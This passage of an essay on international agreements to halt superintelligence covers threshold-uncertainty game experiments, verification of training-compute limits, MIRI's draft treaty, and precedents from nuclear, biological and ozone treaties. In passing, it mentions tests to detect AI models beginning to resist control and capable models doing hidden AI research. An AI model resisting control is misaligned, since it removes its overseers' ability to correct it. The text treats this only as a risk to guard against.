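Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than about 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a player who would lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75. The player is then better off keeping the money, although the chip is worth €7.50 to the group. A chip's cost equals its benefit to the player when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

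| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 and 135–165 conditions, every group suffered the catastrophe. The players still contributed more than predicted for purely self-interested players, partly because the first ten chips were cheap, but not enough to prevent it. Players were also much less trustworthy when the range was wider, though they were the same sort of students playing the same game.

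In real life, people may learn where a threshold is only after they have started to cooperate badly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning would help, using a longer game with 240 participants in Australia. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player began with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group contributed less than the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156, and others to $108–132.

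Hurlstone and colleagues found that 90% of groups contributed at least $120 with a known threshold, 30% with an uncertain one, 40% after the vaguer warning and 70% after the more precise one. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But each condition had only ten groups, so the rise from 30% to 70% could have been due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that got the more precise warning reached $132, which would have made them completely safe and cost each player just $22.

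AI is now much more like the uncertain versions of these games. Nobody knows which system would be the first that people couldn't control, and some developers doubt that there is such a threshold. A government can therefore hope that one more advance will be safe. Research that narrows the uncertainty, such as tests that detect when models begin to resist control, could help diplomacy as well as engineering. But the experiments suggest that narrowing it modestly may do little, and a warning might come too late to act on.

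Extinction would be a far bigger loss, relative to what states would give up through restraint, than €15 was to a student. This is a reason for hope, because the dividing line depends on how much each player would lose. If the loss had been €150, the line would have been about 158 chips, so even the players facing a range of 100–200 would have had a selfish reason to cooperate. But the bigger loss helps only if leaders believe they could suffer it, and even then cooperation wouldn't be certain. Players in all these games may still contribute nothing if they expect everyone else to do the same.

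The games also pooled contributions from six or ten players, so generous players could make up for selfish ones, whereas nobody can make up for a developer that builds a dangerous system. But an agreement between two leading states needs far fewer people to trust one another.

Governments could also agree on an artificial threshold instead of looking for the real one, such as a limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Everyone would then know where the line was. But a state that went slightly over it would probably suffer no disaster, so the threat of disaster would no longer enforce the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that states facing an uncertain threshold create penalties of their own, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. To use such penalties on AI, states would need a way to tell who had crossed the line.

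## Could compliance be checked and enforced?

Compliance is easiest to check when cheating requires something large and visible, only a few suppliers sell the equipment for it, and the forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones. Battleships meet these conditions fairly well, because few shipyards can build them and they are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, but computer viruses meet none of them.

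AI falls somewhere in between. The largest data centers are easy to see, and a handful of companies make the chips inside them. But a data center training a dangerous new model looks much like one running existing models for customers. Inspectors may have to go inside to tell the difference, and states have good reasons to keep them out.

### Inspections that reassure a rival also inform it

Two rivals that both stopped arming would save a lot of money and could be just as safe, yet they rarely agree to do it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the need for monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping the agreement, but what it reveals can also help its rival attack it. For example, to show it has no forbidden missiles at its bases, it has to disclose where the bases are, which gives the rival a list of targets.

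Suppose we could measure access on a scale from 0 to 10. If the rival needs 6 points of access to trust the agreement, and the inspected state can safely give only 4, the two states won't sign, even if both want the limit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes how technology can change these numbers. Better satellites might let the rival see enough without permission that it needs only 3 points from inspections. New ways of hiding weapons might raise its needs to 8. If the inspected state can control what inspectors record, and confirm that they recorded nothing else, it might offer 7 points instead of 4.

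An inspector at an AI data center might learn how to cut off its power or find a way to copy a model's weights. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and Russia handled a similar problem under New START, a treaty that limited their nuclear weapons. The host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors at a data center would need software that similarly limits what they learn, for example by reporting only whether a training run breaks the rules.

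*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 kinds of military technology to find out when civilian uses hinder arms control. It examines how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors then see much that is unrelated to the treaty.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
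|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspections expose a lot, but states need less of them |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones, cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

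By these definitions, AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone. Armies and advertisers can use the same model, and a company can quickly switch many of its chips from one job to another. A treaty can partly avoid this problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors then measure a quantity, which is easier than judging a model's purpose, but they still need access to buildings that may also hold private data and government secrets.

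### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's technical governance team has worked out in detail how such a limit might operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

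Scher and colleagues want every country to join their proposed agreement but would give most of the power to the United States and China, which would start as the only members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan's disputed status is a difficulty because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear plants, under which Taiwan accepts inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

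The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
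| More than 10²³ to retrain a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a training size they thought was safe with 2025 methods and left some room for the methods to improve.

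A limit on computing alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. It also bans work on spreading a training run across many small sites, since that would make the run easier to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they try to allow specialised work such as drug discovery.

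### Finding the chips

The draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

The draft's own estimates show why small clusters are the difficult part:

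| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Could outsiders find it? | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and heat of a cluster that size. To find smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and police work. The last deadline in the table conflicts with the main text of the draft, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip threshold. The longer of the two deadlines is more believable.

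A government can search its own territory fairly thoroughly if it wants to, but its rivals will wonder whether it has. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if Chinese officials declared every chip they knew about, the United States might suspect them of hiding some, and China would have similar suspicions about American intelligence agencies.

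Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. The draft allows resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an owner's declared jobs to see whether they get the same results. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough only for inference. If they can't verify what a cluster is doing, its owner has to turn it off.

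Foreign inspectors would have less access to military and intelligence data centers. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also limits inspection where a government would be most likely to cheat. Chips that can securely report their own activity would reduce the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to make new chips or modify old ones.

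### Finding forbidden research

Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is too little to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

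Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research or make violations less likely. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

| Where a violation might happen | Stronger methods | Weaker methods |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Lie detectors |
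| Declared organisations | AI that reviews code for forbidden work | Signed statements by employees |
| Declared chips | Reviews of training runs for new methods, and monitoring of what people ask models to do | Letting chips run only approved models |

The weaker methods fail for different reasons. Scientists haven't established that lie detectors work as a screening tool, and a well-organised cheat can tell its employees to sign statements of compliance. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Evaluators would also have to show that the approved models can't do forbidden research, which they can't yet do reliably.

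Reviewing training runs for new methods is useful because inspectors don't have to find secret laboratories. Suppose a hidden team discovers a much better way to train AI. To exploit the discovery fully, it needs a large cluster, and inspectors monitor nearly all of those. They would notice an unfamiliar method in the code. The team could still use its discovery on its own hidden chips, so this protection depends on how many it has.

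Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Scher recommends rewards, anonymity and asylum for whistleblowers' families. In the United States, a similar programme for financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

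AI that can do research on its own would weaken this defence, since it could replace most of the 200 people. Scher expects AI to be doing much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement comes into force. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, which is why he considers hidden data centers the hardest problem. The 2025 draft focuses on preventing new training because it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that the models of August 2025 could speed up AI research by much. As models get better at this, inspectors have to monitor inference too, and nobody knows how well they could do it.

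### What would happen to a cheat

A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also request a challenge inspection of any suspect site. If the council agrees, the inspectors must have access within 24 hours. Each country has to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China are its first two members. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which seems a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure these two countries about each other. An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Under the present draft, a refusal would still be informative, since the other side would assume a violation.

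Punishments begin with tighter monitoring, the surrender of chips, and sanctions. If these fail, the draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. This could be a powerful threat against a small country, but using it against the United States or China carries the same risks of war as the threats of sabotage described earlier. The treaty would at least give both sides an agreed line well short of superintelligence.

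There might also be little time to respond. At the speeds in the draft, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. Scher and colleagues accept that this may be too short. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the benefits of existing AI. Alternatively, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. That would be a much stronger deterrent than sanctions, but it is unclear whether either government would accept it.

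### How a halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages, and offer them as one possible route:

1. The United States and China make joint declarations and begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
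3. They negotiate limits and test the inspection methods.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments deal with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Going slowly would give inspectors practice. But while governments were in the first three stages, companies could keep training more capable models, and more chips would spread around the world.

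The draft has no expiry date, but it suggests that the halt might end once alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

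Finke compares conditions for relaxing a halt. A fixed date is easy to verify but is no evidence that AI has become safe. A period without serious AI accidents is only weak evidence, because the next models would be more powerful than those in use during that period. Progress in safety research is the closest of the three to a measure of safety, but states would argue about how much was enough, and companies would lobby for a lenient standard.

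He recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the treaty for two years or let it end. He would let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, because the fastest construction of a leading data center has taken that long. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and would make the country give up its large clusters before leaving.

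Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume the race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could keep the halt going forever by refusing to relax it. Finke's plan is easier to sign and offers more protection against a permanent inspectorate. But five years may be too short for researchers to solve alignment, and AI companies could spend the last year preparing to restart. A longer first term with a required vote at the end might be a reasonable compromise.

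### How long inspectors would need

Baker's history of nuclear verification is encouraging about what inspectors can eventually achieve. He looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret nuclear programmes in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

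The strong systems took a long time to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began by inspecting only research reactors, and extended its checks to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s. It didn't get strong powers to look for undeclared ones until the 1990s. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had nearly built a bomb persuaded governments to change the rules, but agreeing on a model text took until 1997, and each country then had to accept it separately. In 2021, the agency was still trying to rule out secret activities in 60 of the 132 countries under the stronger rules.

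Verification also took years to develop for the other two kinds of treaty. The first American–Soviet limits in 1972 relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and on-site inspections came fifteen years later. The organisation behind the test ban has spent more than two decades building its network of about 300 sensors.

Baker doesn't estimate how long a verification system for AI would take, and these dates are only a rough guide. Most of the delay was political, so two determined governments could move much faster. If they cooperated, they could probably locate and visit the largest data centers within months. Trustworthy checks on what the chips are doing would take perhaps two to five years, based on the estimate for secure chips. The nuclear record suggests that a system able to find well-hidden sites could take a decade or more.

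AI inspectors would also have some disadvantages. They couldn't detect stored chips by their radiation, as nuclear inspectors can with uranium and plutonium. Inspectors in Iraq got a second chance because the bomb wasn't finished, but there might be no second chance after one undetected superintelligence. Baker thinks governments could reduce the difficulties to ones they have managed before if they developed inspection methods that protect secrets and started with a limited system they could expand quickly. His optimism applies only to AI that needs large numbers of specialised chips.

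### What falling costs do to a fixed limit

For now, inspectors could follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory to a declared building by watching a few firms. Scher and colleagues report that in 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors for them. Probably only two or three factories could run the process used to make most of these chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. China is developing its own supply chain, but building one in secret would be extremely hard.

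However, a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

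That example measures the cost of running a model, but a treaty that limits training depends on how many operations it takes to train one. Running costs can fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, and neither changes that number. A developer can even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of training operations needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year.

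If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, after *t* years a developer needs 1/*r*ᵗ as many operations. The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ operations over three years. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need to train a model as capable as one trained at the limit today.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
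|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 13-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours |

At the threefold rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve after three years what takes 27 times as many operations today. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut it to 3.7 × 10²² operations and reduce the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored from 16 chips to less than one, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. The 13-fold row assumes that training requirements fall as fast as running costs, which would make the factor over three years about 2,200, but there is no good evidence that they do.

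The gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors some time. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the limit. If the operations needed fall threefold each year, a run at the limit could produce such a system after about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). If they fall 13-fold each year, it would take 2.7 years. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

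More efficient inference still helps secret research, because a hidden group with a copy of a model that can do AI research could run many more copies on the same chips. Limits on training don't prevent this, and a small cluster might be enough. The 13-fold figure is therefore a good reason to worry about models that already exist, even though it overstates how quickly a limit on training would become obsolete.

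A research ban could slow all of these trends. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% the requirement would fall about 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold. After three years it would be only 28% lower, and the 16 chips would still need about 17 months. Progress might slow much less than effort does, particularly if AI systems did the secret research. But the calculation shows why the draft includes the research ban, even though it would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

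Waiting also makes inspection harder. If governments take four years to build an inspection system and training requirements keep falling threefold a year, inspectors will start out having to catch runs 81 times smaller than those that worry people now. Governments could avoid much of this problem by restricting large training runs and research first and improving inspections later, but until then they would have to trust each other with only satellites, spies and informers to check compliance.

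## What past treaties and technology bans show

No government has yet had to inspect a rival's AI data centers, but people have been trying to restrict weapons for more than two thousand years. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys these attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. Its summary lists 44 attempts, of which 29 worked at least partly, 6 failed outright, 6 were short-lived or later collapsed, and 3 are too old to judge.

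That record is better than a coordination pessimist might expect, but the count is generous. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful if states held back, even with some violations, and they don't estimate what those states would have done without it. Several of the successful agreements also cover things few armies wanted, such as bases on the moon or weapons whose fragments x-rays can't detect.

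### Which weapons states give up

According to Scharre and Lamberth, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they find it, and military value usually matters more. Armies have mostly given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were in widespread use within a few decades.

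If states want a limit, it works best when it is clear, armies can obey it, each side can see whether the other is obeying, and only a few states have to agree. Total bans have held up better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

The rules on submarine warfare broke down because they were too dangerous to obey. Maritime law let a warship sink a merchant vessel only after warning it and getting its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its concealment, and it had no room for the crew. Germany mostly followed the rules at the start of both world wars. But Britain armed its merchant ships, and in the first war it told them that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so German restraint didn't last. The United States protested fiercely about German attacks in the first war, but its own navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within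 hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Rules for new technologies often have loopholes. A declaration of 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas, so in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise governments to define a new weapon by its purpose, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. An AI treaty that followed this advice might ban attempts to build superintelligence. Such a ban would stay relevant, unlike a limit on training operations, which is easy to measure but goes out of date. However, inspectors would have to guess at a developer's intentions.

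The longest restriction in the survey is Japan's near-abandonment of firearms, which lasted about 250 years. In 1607 the new Tokugawa government required all gunsmiths to move to one city, and it then approved very few orders for guns. But this government had just defeated its domestic rivals, so its success is evidence of what a central authority can do and only weak evidence about agreements between rivals.

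Two rivals find it easier to agree than five, and several Cold War treaties collapsed once their members began to worry about other countries' weapons. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, didn't restrict China. Russia then tested missiles that the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

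States keep these agreements mainly because they fear that a rival will retaliate in kind if they don't. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This fear deters violations only if the other side would still be able to retaliate, which is another reason for an AI treaty to set its limits well short of superintelligence.

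### Do treaties change what states do?

A state that keeps a treaty might have behaved the same way without one. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the first systematic attempt to measure the effects of treaties of every kind. Their team collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Some studies measured trade and others health or human rights, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale.

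Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

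Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This suggests that inspections under an AI treaty will achieve little if nobody acts on the violations they find. Treaties also tended to work less well when more countries negotiated them, which is a reason to start with the United States and China.

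Scharre and Lamberth's survey looks much more hopeful, partly because it counts a ban as successful when states don't build the weapon, whether or not the ban is the reason. Suppose 90% of the states that sign a ban never build the weapon, and 90% of similar states that didn't sign never build it either. The survey would count the ban as a success, but a statistical study would find that it had no effect.

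The statistics are weaker evidence about arms control than about trade, though. They leave out treaties between two countries, which include most of the important American–Soviet ones. Every country publishes trade figures, but nobody can count the wars that a treaty prevented. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that many treaties have too few studies to detect a benefit. And an average can hide a great success, such as the treaty on the ozone layer.

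### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an enforced halt on AI, or for a single international project, failed. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. Other countries would agree not to build a bomb, while the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

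The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it rejected Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

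No agreement was in force, and each side had reason to expect the other to cheat. Soviet spies had stolen secrets from the American bomb project while the two countries were allies, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works attribute the failure to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy, American domestic politics, and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

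China could have the same suspicion about a halt on AI, which would freeze an American lead. But that lead is only some months, whereas in 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, so the two sides should find it easier to agree on a fair starting point. Removing the American and Chinese vetoes over inspections would strengthen MIRI's draft treaty, but it could also lead either country to reject it, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have taken away its veto.

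Nobody knows whether a more generous offer would have worked, because Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb on any terms. But the episode shows how quickly political limits can change. Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a period when leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. Nearly every other country has given up the bomb by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. In return, the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other four are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed, left, and then tested a bomb.

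Dozens of countries could have tried to cheat on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Baker cites a count of only seven that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None is known to have built a bomb while still a member. As far as anyone knows, no member has tried to take a significant amount of nuclear material from a plant that inspectors were watching under the treaty's standard agreements. The more ambitious cheats built secret plants, which inspectors have found mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. AI inspectors should likewise expect violators to avoid the declared data centers.

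The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was giving a warning, which is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Many countries had little need for a bomb because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them, and building one was difficult anyway. Israel also bombed reactors in two member countries, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Promises, inspections, alliances, spying and force all contributed.

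The NPT is a success by the standards of arms control because the world has survived having nine nuclear powers. A treaty on a technology that could kill everyone the first time someone gets it wrong has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose each serious attempt to cheat on an AI halt has a one in seven chance of succeeding, which is roughly North Korea's share of Baker's seven cases. If three states try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (6/7)³, or about 37%. This estimate rests on a tiny sample, and a temporary halt would give cheats less time than the NPT has, but even a treaty that is very good by past standards could leave a large risk.

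### American and Russian limits

The treaty's recognised nuclear powers have kept their bombs, but the two largest, the United States and Russia, agreed to limit theirs. The last of these agreements, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving no such limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

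The six months passed without a new treaty. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides weren't talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

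(The account of who refused whom comes from the Russian side. Russia had itself suspended its participation in New START in 2023.)

In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) reports for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that a nuclear war can't be won and must never be fought. Their agreement acknowledges the risk but doesn't limit any country's weapons.

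The nuclear limits lasted as long as they did partly because neither side gave up much. Each could still destroy the other, even if the other cheated a little. A side that secretly deployed 100 extra warheads would have exceeded the limit by about 6%, and its rival could still have retaliated. A secret AI training run might bring a much larger advantage.

Japan's position in the 1920s is a precedent for China's part in the dispute. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the relative sizes of their fleets, and Japan was allowed three tons of warships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan resented its share and eventually let the agreement expire, but the limits lasted 14 years. A halt on AI of that length could give safety researchers most or all of the time they need, though it would be a poor result for a ban meant to be permanent.

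### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The weapons were unpredictable and most armies didn't want them, so most members gave up little by joining. Any state with a decent pharmaceutical industry could break the ban, and the convention has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious but had no proof, and they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President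 Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. American and British teams then visited some Russian sites, but the visits stopped after the governments quarrelled over access.

This history weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. If the Soviet programme had only 10,000 workers for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one decisive informant in 150,000 worker-years. At that rate, the annual chance of exposing a secret AI project with 200 staff would be about 0.13%, compared with 87% in the earlier example, where each person had a 1% chance of reporting it. The figure would be higher in a freer country, because the Soviet Union was a closed police state and most workers knew only their own part of the programme. But rivals may worry most about the countries where whistleblowers are least likely to come forward.

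Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That rating is reasonable if the aim is to keep most countries from building these weapons, but it is much less comforting if one large secret programme could cause an existential catastrophe.

The Biological Weapons Convention's broad wording has remained useful as technology has changed, but its lack of inspections is still a weakness. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the convention never mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally apply such treaties to new techniques. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

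### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the great success among environmental treaties. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how it grew out of a 1985 framework that didn't require direct action against the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Countries agreed to limits on those chemicals in the Protocol two years later. They have since strengthened it several times with advice from three expert panels, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains.

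Under the Montreal Protocol, countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were useful in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam but had almost no military value. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The protocol is the only UN environmental agreement that every country has ratified, according to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

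Without the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer might have collapsed by 2040, in the worst case described in Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021). *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) also credits consumer boycotts and technical innovation for the ozone layer's improvement. Every country had the same reason to want the ozone layer restored, and none expected to gain a military advantage by using more ozone-depleting chemicals.

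Any factory with the right equipment could make banned chemicals, and some did. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

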